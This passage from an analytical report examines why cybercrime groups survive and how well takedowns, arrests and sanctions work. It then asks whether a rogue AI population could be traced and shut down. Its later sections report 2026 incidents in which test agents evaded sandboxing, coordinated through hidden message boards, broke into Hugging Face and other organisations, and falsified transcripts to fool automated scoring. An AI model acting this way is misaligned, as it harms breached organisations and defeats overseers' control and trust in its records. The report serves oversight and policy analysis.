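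Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. That alone doesn't make the country a safe haven, since many countries refuse to extradite their own nationals and prosecute them at home instead. Russia sometimes does the same, as when it arrested members of REvil, so cybercriminals there are safe only as long as officials choose to protect them. For a few, such as the leader of Evil Corp, that protection also depends on family connections. Officials can also be motivated by bribes, as with the Cambodian scam compounds, and not only by hostility to the victims' governments.

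### Limited police capacity

Some criminals work undisturbed in The Hague, which safe havens can't explain. The hosting company that Dutch police raided there in November 2025 had already come up in dozens of investigations, and its servers were well within reach of a competent and willing police force.

Some identified groups probably aren't stopped partly because stopping one takes so much work. The KillSec investigation took about 20 months, involved ten countries and led to three arrests. Police can't mount an operation on that scale against each of the hundred or more active ransomware brands, so they have to choose, and a group they rank low may keep operating even if its members live nearby.

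Figures on workload also support this. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints in 2024. In Britain, a parliamentary committee reported in 2022 that fraud made up about 40% of crime in England and Wales but received about 2% of police funding. Much of that fraud happens online, though the 40% figure also includes offences that don't involve hacking. More money also wouldn't help police reach suspects in Russia.

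The best-known estimate of how often cybercrime leads to an arrest dates back to 2018, when the American think tank Third Way compared US enforcement figures with complaints to the FBI's centre. It put the rate at about 0.3% of reported incidents, and suggested that counting unreported crimes might bring the true figure nearer to 0.05%.

This number doesn't prove near-total impunity, though people often quote it as proof. It covers one country, and its complaints range from petty scams to attacks that shut down a business. It also compares crimes with arrests, although one offender can commit hundreds of crimes. In the KillSec case, three arrests for about 1,000 suspected attacks also comes to 0.3%, yet police had seized the group's site and servers and were holding its suspected leader. A better measure of how well police do against groups would be the share of known groups they stop, but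 the list of all identified groups needed to calculate it is missing.

### The standard of proof

Investigators can be confident about who runs an operation long before prosecutors can convict anyone, because a conviction requires the strongest proof. A security researcher can publish a name based on a good argument. The British government can impose sanctions if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was involved. A US grand jury needs probable cause to indict, and a criminal court will convict only if prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

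The usual difficulty is showing who was at the keyboard. Prosecutors in Alaska charged Jacob Butler, a 23-year-old from Ottawa, with helping to run KimWolf, a botnet that customers could hire to knock websites offline. According to Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet*, investigators linked him to it through internet addresses, account details, payment records and messages. They needed legal process to get these records. If the company holding the data is abroad, a request can take months and may fail.

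The best evidence is often in the suspect's home. A profile picture led Spanish police to a suspect, but it would prove little in court. When they carried out searches, they found phones, computers and cryptocurrency wallets, and an initial examination showed payments that matched ransoms from some of the victims. Police could make these searches only because Spanish judges could authorise them. A safe haven therefore protects the evidence as well as the person, so a case against someone in St Petersburg may stay weak.

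It is hard to say how many groups survive because police know who is responsible but can't prove it, since police rarely announce such cases. Yalishanda, a Russian hosting provider, looks like an example, because a journalist named him six years before governments sanctioned him. But he was in Russia all along, so better evidence might not have changed anything.

### Intermediaries

A hosting company or messaging app can usually drop a customer within minutes under its terms of service, without proof beyond reasonable doubt. But the law often doesn't require it to look for criminals. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, and governments may not impose a general duty to monitor customers. A host that receives a specific complaint must act on it or risk losing that protection. Lawmakers had a good reason for this, because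 a company penalized for every bad customer would cut off many innocent ones. However, these rules also mean that a host has little to gain by looking closely at who its customers are. Address registries know even less about those customers.

Incentives matter as much as duties, as the KimWolf botnet illustrates. It infected more than a million devices, including digital photo frames and web cameras. The owner of an infected photo frame might never notice, and its manufacturer has already been paid, so neither has much incentive to fix it. The botnet's attacks harmed other people, some of whom lost more than $1 million. The attacks reached a record of nearly 30 terabits per second.

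Other companies had good reason to help. The US Justice Department thanked about 20 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Google, whose business includes keeping customers online during such attacks. American authorities and their partners seized the botnet's control servers in March 2026, the month before prosecutors charged Butler. The companies whose products made the botnet possible were mostly not the ones that suffered the harm, and this kind of mismatch probably explains much of the inaction elsewhere. Telegram's long tolerance of Xinbi fits the same pattern, since the people whom scammers robbed were mostly not the market's customers.

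### The choice to watch

In the summer of 2017, the Dutch police were running Hansa, one of the largest drug markets on the dark web, and to its customers it seemed to be working normally.

The Dutch police had located Hansa's servers and identified its two administrators, who lived in Germany. German police were already investigating the same men over a site that sold pirated e-books, so they could arrest them without revealing an interest in Hansa. They arrested the men on 20 June, and the Dutch police moved the market to servers they controlled. The Dutch police then rewrote parts of the site so that it recorded users' passwords and saved messages before encrypting them. They also deleted the sellers' product photos and blamed a technical fault, so that sellers would upload them again, this time with any hidden location data intact.

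Two weeks later the FBI and its partners shut AlphaBay, the biggest market at the time, without explaining why it had gone offline. Its users looked for an alternative, and the number of people joining Hansa rose eightfold. The police had planned for this. When they closed Hansa on 20 July, they had data on about 420,000 users, including at least 10,000 delivery addresses.

About 27,000 sales went through the market while the police ran it. Officers banned the opioid fentanyl and tried to intercept packages, but many of the other drugs must have reached buyers. Closing the market immediately would have prevented those sales, though it would also have sent the users to another market and left the police with far less information about them.

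Investigators have used the same approach against ransomware. In July 2022 the FBI got into the network of a group called Hive and stayed there secretly for about six months. The FBI passed decryption keys to more than 300 victims who were under attack, which US officials estimated saved $130 million in ransoms. Hive's leak site was open throughout, so its presence online did not mean that the authorities were doing nothing.

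Outsiders usually can't tell whether police are waiting deliberately or neglecting a case. Police from 18 countries took part in the case against First VPN, a service that hid the origin of attacks by 25 ransomware groups. The investigation began in December 2021, according to The Hacker News' *First VPN Dismantled in Global Takedown Over Use by 25 Ransomware Groups* (2026), and the takedown came in May 2026. Those four and a half years might reflect a shortage of staff, slow legal requests, a decision to keep collecting data on the users, or some mixture of these. The wait in the KillSec case was shorter and easier to explain. Prosecutors had an indictment on 16 September, and police waited two weeks to make the arrest, evidently so that nobody in the other countries would be warned.

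Some delays that look like failures are therefore deliberate, and a few of the surviving groups on any list may already be under police control. But police can watch a group only if they have access to it, and they need to be able to shut it down once they have learned enough. Watching also becomes riskier if the target is growing. The police running Hansa could close it whenever they liked, but investigators could not do the same to a rogue AI population that was copying itself onto new machines while they studied it.

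### An illustration with numbers

Simple arithmetic shows why better detection may do little to stop groups that police can't reach. Suppose that stopping a group by arrest takes four steps, each with a probability that assumes the previous step has succeeded. Investigators identify the group (0.95), put a legal name to a key person (0.6), reach that person (0.2) and thereby end the operation (0.7). These numbers are invented. The chance that all four steps succeed is their product:

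0.95 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7 ≈ 0.08, or 8%.

| Change | Chance of ending the operation |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| Identify every group (0.95 to 1) | 8.4% |
| End every operation after an arrest (0.7 to 1) | 11.4% |
| Name a key person every time (0.6 to 1) | 13.3% |
| Double the chance of reaching that person (0.2 to 0.4) | 16.0% |

Perfect identification would add less than half a percentage point, because identification was already nearly perfect. Reach has the most room to improve, but it isn't necessarily the best place to spend money. Persuading Russia to hand over suspects might be impossible at any price, while a few more analysts could raise the chance of naming them.

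In practice, improving one step can change the others, which the model does not account for. A search of a suspect's home can reveal the names of others, as investigators hope it will in the KillSec case, so better reach would also improve attribution. Better detection might mostly find groups that hide well, whose members would be harder than average to name.

It also ignores time. If police had a 0.2 chance of reaching each named suspect every year, they would reach about 67% within five years (1 − 0.8⁵). But if one suspect in five lives in a cooperative country and the others never leave Russia, the figure would stay at 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since the 8Base suspects did leave.

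The biggest omission from the four-step calculation is that operations can end without arrests. Police can seize a group's servers, a supplier can cut it off, governments can freeze its money, and its members can fall out or retire. If these end 15% of the operations that arrests don't, the share that ends rises from 8% to about 22%. Most of these measures don't require knowing a suspect's legal name, but investigators do need to find the servers, accounts or wallets. Better detection could therefore matter much more than the calculation suggests, if it finds something police or companies can act on.

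## How much do takedowns achieve, and for how long?

Police can seize a server without arresting anyone, but the owner may have another one running by the next morning. Researchers have most carefully measured the effect of seizures on a fairly petty kind of cybercrime, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. Websites called booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month. An attack typically lasts five or ten minutes, long enough to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

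*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies two waves of seizures. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains from 48 of the largest booters, about half of all those in business. Police also arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. On 5 May 2023 the US authorities seized another 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December. Meanwhile, the NCA ran fake booters that let customers register and then showed them a warning.

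### How the researchers measured the effect

The seized domains redirected visitors to a page that the researchers hosted, so the researchers could log everyone who still tried to reach the sites. They recorded 20.7 million requests by the end of July 2023 and filtered out search engines and other bots. For sites they didn't control, they used traffic estimates from the analytics company Similarweb, and these estimates tracked their own logs fairly well.

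Counting attacks was harder, because nobody sees them all. Many booters send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. This works with services that use UDP, a protocol that doesn't check who sent a message. Two of the study's data sources, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoy servers that attackers try to use for this. The security company Netscout supplied alerts from its customers, and these alerts also cover attacks that use another protocol, TCP. The team also visited 207 booters every Monday and recorded how many attacks each claimed to have carried out.

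Attack numbers rise and fall with the seasons even without takedowns, so the researchers fitted a regression model to each series. The model estimates the number of attacks expected each week from the long-term trend and the time of year, and includes a separate term for each wave of seizures. For Hopscotch, the first wave's coefficient was −0.4991. The model uses a logarithmic scale, so attacks were at e^(−0.4991), or about 61%, of the expected level, a fall of 39%. The last column of the table converts the other coefficients in the same way.

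| Source | Attacks per week before the first wave | Attacks per week after | Fall relative to the expected level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1%, not statistically significant |
| Booters' own figures | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues summarise this as a 20–40% cut in global attack volume. The size of the cut is quite uncertain. For Hopscotch alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3% to one of about 62%. Attacks also often dip around Christmas, and two of the four datasets show a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown. They therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. They are more confident about how long the cut lasted, since every dataset shows attacks recovering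 within about six weeks. In the Hopscotch data, attacks then rose above their old level.

### Why the attacks came back

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never reopened. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their source code for sale or looking for freelance work. The other 25 booters reopened after a median of 19 hours, usually under nearly the same name with a different ending.

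The researchers estimated that the reopened sites lost 80–90% of the traffic that the seized sites used to get, though their rounded daily figures (20,000 to 25,000 visits before, about 5,000 after) suggest slightly less. So the reopened sites probably don't explain the recovery in attacks. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, had survived the seizures, but they didn't grow much faster than before. According to the booters' own figures, most of the recovery came from small new sites. Customers also knew where to look, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized domain tried at least one other.

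The second wave achieved much less. All 11 booters came back, with a median delay of 42 hours, and none of the datasets shows a significant fall in attacks. Nine of the 11 had already reopened once, so police were mostly dealing with the people least likely to quit. These operators also had practice, and typically got the site running on a new domain about an hour after registering it.

The campaign did more to change how people felt about the risk. Five years earlier, users of Hack Forums, a popular site for novice hackers, had mostly dismissed British police as unskilled and short of resources. By 2023 more of them were talking about arrest, and fewer claimed that booters were legal. Messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300 over two months. The researchers attribute the change in attitudes to the whole campaign, not just the second wave, and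 there were few relevant forum posts. Some of the researchers had helped police test and rank the booters beforehand, so they were not fully independent, though the result they reported was rather disappointing.

A much cheaper measure, which cost a few thousand pounds, had worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Earlier research cited by Vu and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect vanished soon after the adverts stopped.

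### Interventions against ransomware groups

Ransomware groups have fewer customers than booters and earn far more from each crime, so they may react differently to takedowns. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues studied this using data on 12,250 victims that 134 groups had listed on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. They searched security blogs for actions against each group and found 29 in total, most of them by police or governments.

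Twelve of these interventions came after the group had stopped listing victims or changed its name, including four of the five rounds of sanctions. For the remaining 17, a group counted as continuing if it listed new victims after the intervention, stopped if it listed none, and rebranded if it reappeared under another name.

| Intervention | Continued | Stopped | Rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 2 | 1 | 0 |
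| Sanctions | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryptocurrency freeze | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Free decryption tool | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak site takedown | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and arrests | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown and decryption tool | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Takedown, decryption tool and arrests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 2 |

When police combined a takedown with arrests, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive stopped, but LockBit did not. This fits what happened to KillSec, but four cases can't establish much. Takedowns alone did better than many practitioners expected. Nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the researchers interviewed thought that seizing a leak site would be mainly symbolic, yet two of the three groups that faced only a takedown stopped.

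Meurs and colleagues didn't compare these groups with similar ones that police had left alone, so the totals can't be read as a success rate of about 40%. They tested that figure only against zero, so their statistically significant result means little more than that some groups do stop. Some of the seven might have closed anyway, because ransomware brands are short-lived. One estimate they cite puts the average life of a strain in 2022 at 70 days. But police tended to pick groups with many victims and large targets, and such groups may have been less likely than most to close on their own.

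A silent leak site doesn't prove that the people behind it have retired. A group called Hunters International was later found with Hive's software. Hive's operators said they had sold it, and researchers accepted that Hunters International was a separate group.

Meurs and colleagues found no significant drop in victims among groups that carried on afterwards (p = 0.143), although they report fewer victims in their abstract. Cl0p had listed 66 victims when police arrested six alleged members of its money-laundering arm in June 2021. It listed 464 more by the end of the study.

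These before-and-after counts are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. LockBit's third version had 1,574 victims before Operation Cronos and 19 after, but the second count covers only the two weeks between the takedown and 4 March 2024, when the data end. That is still more than one victim a day. Trend Micro later showed that LockBit was reposting old victims at the time, so the true number may be lower than 19.

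The researchers recommend frequent small interventions over a single large one. Their study doesn't compare the two, and the booter seizures offer limited support for the recommendation at best. A second round of seizures within five months had little effect on attacks, though it may have made users more uneasy.

### Comparing seizures, arrests, sanctions and attacks on reputation

Counting the groups that survive misses a lot, because a group can stop listing victims while its members move elsewhere, or carry on after losing most of its business. In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, a report by RUSI and the research group Virtual Routes, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose grading each intervention on its severity (how badly it hurts the criminals), scope (how far the damage spreads), longevity and reversibility (how long the damage lasts and how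 easily the criminals can undo it), and signalling value (what other people learn from it). They illustrate the framework with REvil, Hive, LockBit and the malware network Emotet, and separate effects on one group from effects on the whole criminal market.

The table applies the four dimensions to the cases discussed so far. The gradings are rough, and Smeets and colleagues did not make them.

| Action | Severity | Scope | Longevity and reversibility | Signalling value |
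|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures | High at first | Usually one service, but wider if police hit a shared supplier | Operators can often rebuild in days, though police keep any data they copied | Fades if the site soon returns |
| Arrests | High for a core developer, low for a money launderer | A few people, plus anyone their devices expose | Hard to undo while the suspect is in custody | Strong in countries where police can make arrests, weaker in Russia |
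| Sanctions | Low at first, higher if victims and suppliers pull out | Named parties and those who deal with them | Can last for years, but a new company or brand may avoid them | Public, and often aimed at banks and hosts |
| Attacks on reputation | High for a service that recruits strangers, low for a closed group | Can spread suspicion to rival services | Hard to repair under the same name | High, since changing people's minds is the aim |

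How much crime a takedown disrupts depends heavily on the target. When two carriers disconnected the hosting company McColo, spam fell worldwide for about four months because several botnets relied on it. Hitting one service hard can still achieve little overall if its users can move to another. Huione Guarantee lost nearly all its business after Telegram banned it, but a sister marketplace took in the merchants.

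Reputation is the newest target and the hardest to measure. RUSI's *Measuring Offensive Cyber Effects with Brand Monitoring* proposes tracking the damage in three stages. Analysts would first look for shock within the group, such as a sudden drop in Telegram messages or a change in their tone, and then for members blaming each other or moving to other channels. Finally, they would check whether other criminals still wanted to work with the group and whether victims still paid it. The proposal draws on Cronos, but it is early and has no measured results. Vu and colleagues' count of Telegram messages is close to what the first stage calls for, but it also shows the difficulty, since the channels went quiet for two months while attacks recovered in about six weeks.

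### Sanctions

According to RUSI's *UK Sanctions Implementation and Strategy Taskforce*, Britain's sanctions on ransomware criminals aim to expose who they are, make it harder for them to profit, and reduce other criminals' trust in the services they run. None of these aims requires an arrest. British officials accept that the direct penalties matter little to most of the people sanctioned, who have no assets in Britain and no plans to visit.

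Those officials made that concession at a later RUSI meeting on sanctions against state-backed hackers. In Computer Weekly's *Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi*, Gonzalo Saiz concludes that the practical effect of sanctions is very uneven. They can raise an operation's costs and discourage others from dealing with its members, and they work best as part of a wider campaign. RUSI says preventing every hostile operation is unachievable.

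Much of the effect of sanctions comes through third parties. A cryptocurrency exchange may drop a customer to avoid the risk of breaking the law, even if the customer has never been to the country that imposed the sanctions. One participant called this "toxifying" the operation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Cyber Ecosystems Weakened by Sanctions, Report Reveals*. The United States prefers to name individuals because a group can dissolve or change its name more easily than a person can change identity. The EU needs all 27 members to agree on sanctions and tends to use them more to send a message than to disrupt operations.

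All this is informed expert opinion, mostly not backed by measurement. RUSI itself asks governments to state what each set of sanctions is for and to publish better data on the results. *Fighting Cyber Attacks with Sanctions*, an academic study of past cases, covers only sanctions that governments imposed, so it can't show how often a threat of sanctions was enough.

Most of the sanctions in Meurs and colleagues' data came after the named ransomware brand had disappeared, so they appear to have had little effect on it. Sanctions on a person can still affect him when he moves to another brand, as happened to members of Evil Corp, and the Dutch investigation of WorkTitans began with a suspected breach of sanctions. But to hurt a particular ransomware service, governments have to act while it is still using its name.

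### More attacks, less money

Police action that worked across the whole ransomware market should reduce total attacks, but no reduction was apparent by April 2024. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in *The Ransomware Task Force* (2024) that the rate and scale of attacks were "not diminishing and may be growing".

Chainalysis estimates ransom payments by tracing cryptocurrency. Its first estimates were $457 million for 2022, $1.1 billion for 2023, and about $814 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. These estimates tend to rise as analysts link more wallets to ransomware, and Chainalysis later raised 2022 to $567 million, 2023 to $1.25 billion and 2024 to $892 million. The first estimate for 2025 is 8% below the revised figure for 2024, but about level with the first estimate for that year. Payments probably fell by roughly a third in 2024 and then levelled off.

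Attacks, by contrast, increased. Chainalysis reported that ransomware groups claimed about 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. Check Point counted 2,830 listed victims in the third quarter of 2026 alone, close to the yearly average of about 2,900 in the older data that Meurs and colleagues used, although the two counts come from different trackers.

The two trends are compatible because total income is the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment. A fall in the share who pay or in the average payment can outweigh a rise in attacks.

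Leak-site counts also exaggerate the contrast, since the sites mostly list victims who refused to pay. Suppose 100 companies are attacked and half pay. The other 50 appear on leak sites. If only 28 pay, the rate Chainalysis estimates for 2025, the number listed rises to 72, a 44% increase with the same number of attacks.

Attacks have probably increased as well. Access to a company's network is cheap, anyone can use the leaked LockBit software, and an attacker who expects fewer victims to pay has a reason to attack more of them. Small companies may be easier to break into, but they can't pay as much.

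Police deserve some of the credit for the fall in payments. They gave Hive's victims free decryption keys, and they showed that LockBit had kept data it promised to delete, which gave later victims a good reason not to pay for such promises. Sanctions made some payments legally risky. The consultancy S-RM (2025) thought takedowns "may be squeezing ransomware revenues", and that caution seems right, because companies were also improving their backups. Ransomware still pays well enough to attract new groups, and one contributor to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* blames governments that don't apply money-laundering rules to cryptocurrency.

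### A model of removal and regrowth

Adam Hickey, a former US Justice Department official, compared this work to "bailing water out of a leaky boat" in Blackpoint Cyber's *The LockBit takedown is a victory, but it may be fleeting*. You never finish, he said, but you'd be worse off without the pail. How much water stays in the boat depends on how fast it leaks and how fast you bail. Ecologists use a simple equation for the same problem in fisheries:

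dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

Here N is the number of criminal services in operation, t is time in weeks, and dN/dt is how fast N changes. The growth rate r is how fast the services would multiply if there were only a few and nobody interfered, so r = 0.10 means 10% a week. The ceiling K is the largest number of services the market can support. The removal rate h is the share of active services that police close each week.

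Growth slows as the market fills up, because (1 − N/K) shrinks towards zero. The population stops changing when growth equals removal, or r(1 − N/K) = h. Solving for N gives a stable population of K(1 − h/r), provided h is below r. If police remove services at least as fast as they can multiply, the population falls towards zero.

With r = 0.10 and h = 0.04, the population settles at 60% of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 services, 60 remain, and police must close 2.4 a week to keep the number there. If they double h to 0.08, 20 remain and police close 1.6 a week. The better policy results in fewer takedowns, which is another reason not to judge police by how many disruptions they record.

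A single strike does much less. Suppose police close half of a full population and then stop. The equation then gives N = K/(1 + e^(−rt)), and N returns to 90% of K when t = ln 9/r, or about 22 weeks with r = 0.10. Even if the strike closed 90% of the services, recovery to the same level would take only about 44 weeks, because a population grows proportionally faster when it is small.

These numbers are illustrative, and the booter market seems to have recovered much faster. If attacks fell by 40% and were back to 95% of their old level after six weeks, the weekly growth rate r would be about 0.42. To hold attacks at 60% of the ceiling, police would have had to remove about 17% of the market's capacity every week, but they waited nearly five months between waves. Software that could copy itself without waiting for anyone to register a domain might have an even higher r, and the weekly removal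 rate h would have to rise in proportion.

Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. It treats all services as equal, yet two booters claimed over half of all attacks. It also keeps r and h constant, but operators learn from each takedown and police catch the careless ones first, so the survivors are harder to remove. K can change too, and the NCA's adverts probably worked by lowering it, since they discouraged customers and closed no sites. The equation also doesn't allow for new people entering from outside, who could refill a market that police have emptied.

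The assumption that police remove a fixed share of services is also doubtful. A unit with a fixed staff might instead close a fixed number each week, however many there are. Suppose police can close 1.6 services a week, with the same r of 0.10 and ceiling of 100. Starting from a full market, the population settles at 80, so the effort seems to achieve little. But if one large strike first cuts the population below 20, the remaining services can't replace 1.6 a week, and the same routine effort eventually closes them all. Under this assumption, a big takedown achieves far more if police keep working afterwards, provided they can still find the last few services as easily as the first.

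## Could a rogue AI population be found, traced and shut down today?

There is no public record of anyone fighting a rogue AI population, so researchers can't measure takedowns as they do for booters. The closest evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents got into outside organisations' computers without permission while their own developers were training or testing them. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and visiting websites. The dates of these incidents show how long people took to notice the agents and work out whose they were.

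### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had meant to cut off from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that agents got around the internet restrictions from 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

Some of the test's tasks seemed impossible, and the agents were looking for a way to pass anyway. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt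 works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off their network access. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but did not know which model was behind them or who was running it. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

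The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert flagged agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network, but at first nobody connected this to the break-in. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company had identified the culprit alone, but they did so within a day of comparing their evidence.

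Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the same improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server, OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had built a new message board and were back on the internet.

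Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July alert didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

OpenAI owned the machines, yet needed more than a week to shut everything down. It began stopping the tests after the alert on 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported they had shut down the whole family of research models involved. But on 29 July they stopped another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

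### Intrusions that the victims missed

Most of the other organisations that the agents entered did not notice. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its records after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed the government at a publicly available address to report the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The Prime Minister made the breach public on 24 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026).

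OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that this was a mistake. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

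India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a similar warning on 15 October. Several developers had told the agency that their agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data. None of those organisations had detected this, according to Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*. A senior official later told The Indian Express that the developers were OpenAI and Anthropic, as reported in *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. In July, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude broke into three companies' systems during tests, and those companies had not detected it either, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*.

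The table lists these cases and one later attack on the AI search company Perplexity, whose operator is unknown. All dates are in 2026.

| Target | Act | Noticed | Attributed | Disclosed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 19 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 13 July at Hugging Face; 19–29 July at OpenAI |
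| Medicare portal, Australia | 18 June | August (OpenAI) | August (OpenAI) | 10 September to the government; 24 September to the public | No intervention known |
| Three companies | From April | By July (Anthropic) | By July (Anthropic) | July | No details public |
| Several Indian organisations | No dates public | During developers' own reviews | During the same reviews | 15 October | No details public |
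| Perplexity | Late October to early November | 2 November (Perplexity) | Operator not publicly identified | By 3 December | Attempts on Perplexity failed |

Delays like these would matter more if the agents could copy themselves. If a population doubled every week, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would roughly triple in the 11 days between the first action against Hugging Face and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. It would grow about 4,000-fold in the 12 weeks between the Medicare access and OpenAI's email to the government.

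Searching for past incidents is also expensive, even for a company that has all the records. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data with AI models running on some 7,000 processors. It had notified over 100 organisations of incidents in which agents did things nobody had intended. Its review of tests went back to November 2025, so more cases may emerge.

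Most of these dates come from the developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They weren't asked to examine OpenAI's own investigation, so they didn't check when the company first noticed the agents or how it traced them. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removal. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to get much more access, including complete transcripts and interviews with staff.

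The agents' records weren't fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. The changes were small, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they meant to fool the automated scoring rather than human investigators. But anyone tracing a rogue agent through its logs would have to consider whether the agent had edited them.

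### Attacks with an unknown operator

The attack on Perplexity was real, not a developer's test. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that someone used freely available software to run an agent that worked almost entirely by itself. It was looking for credentials to use two of the latest AI models through Amazon's cloud. The accounts it used dated from 24 to 28 October, and Perplexity's AI software flagged the activity on 2 November.

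Investigators then found an exposed server with more than 10,000 files from the campaign, including material on two other companies where related attacks had obtained cloud credentials. Nobody has publicly named the person behind the attack. The agent was seeking access to compute that somebody else pays for, which an independent AI population would also need, but there is no sign that it was acting without a human operator.

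Similar attacks have appeared elsewhere. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a breach that an AI agent allegedly carried out from the initial login to the theft of personal data. CERT-In found that criminals were using ready-made AI hacking tools against Indian companies and that the time from break-in to damage had fallen from days to hours. When victims only partly repaired their systems, the attackers returned on a larger scale. A defender who takes a week to trace such an attack will usually be too late to prevent the harm, though the evidence may still help to stop the next one.

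### Agents that their developers could switch off

None of the developers' incidents tested whether anyone could suppress an independent population. The agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but the models that chose those commands ran on processors that OpenAI controlled. Once staff understood what was happening, they could stop the tests, lock away the models and rebuild the affected machines without a warrant, a foreign government's help or a hosting company's cooperation.

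Attribution was also easier than it might be next time, because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and chose to contact Hugging Face. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers (the weights) that make it work. There might be no central records of what such a model did, and no one who felt responsible for explaining it. Tracing it would mean finding out which model it was, which machines it was running on and who was paying for them, and there might be no person behind it.

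As of early December 2026, no public report documents a rogue AI population. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, called loss of control "hypothetical", but listed copying weights to outside servers among the behaviours that AI systems have shown. To become a population, copied weights would also need processors to run on and some way to keep access to them.

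The absence of reports is only modest evidence that no such population exists. Most victims of the developers' agents noticed nothing until the developers told them, and a small population that avoided conspicuous crimes might also go unnoticed. A large one would be harder to miss, because it would need a lot of compute and somebody would be paying for it.

### RAND's simulated rogue-AI attack

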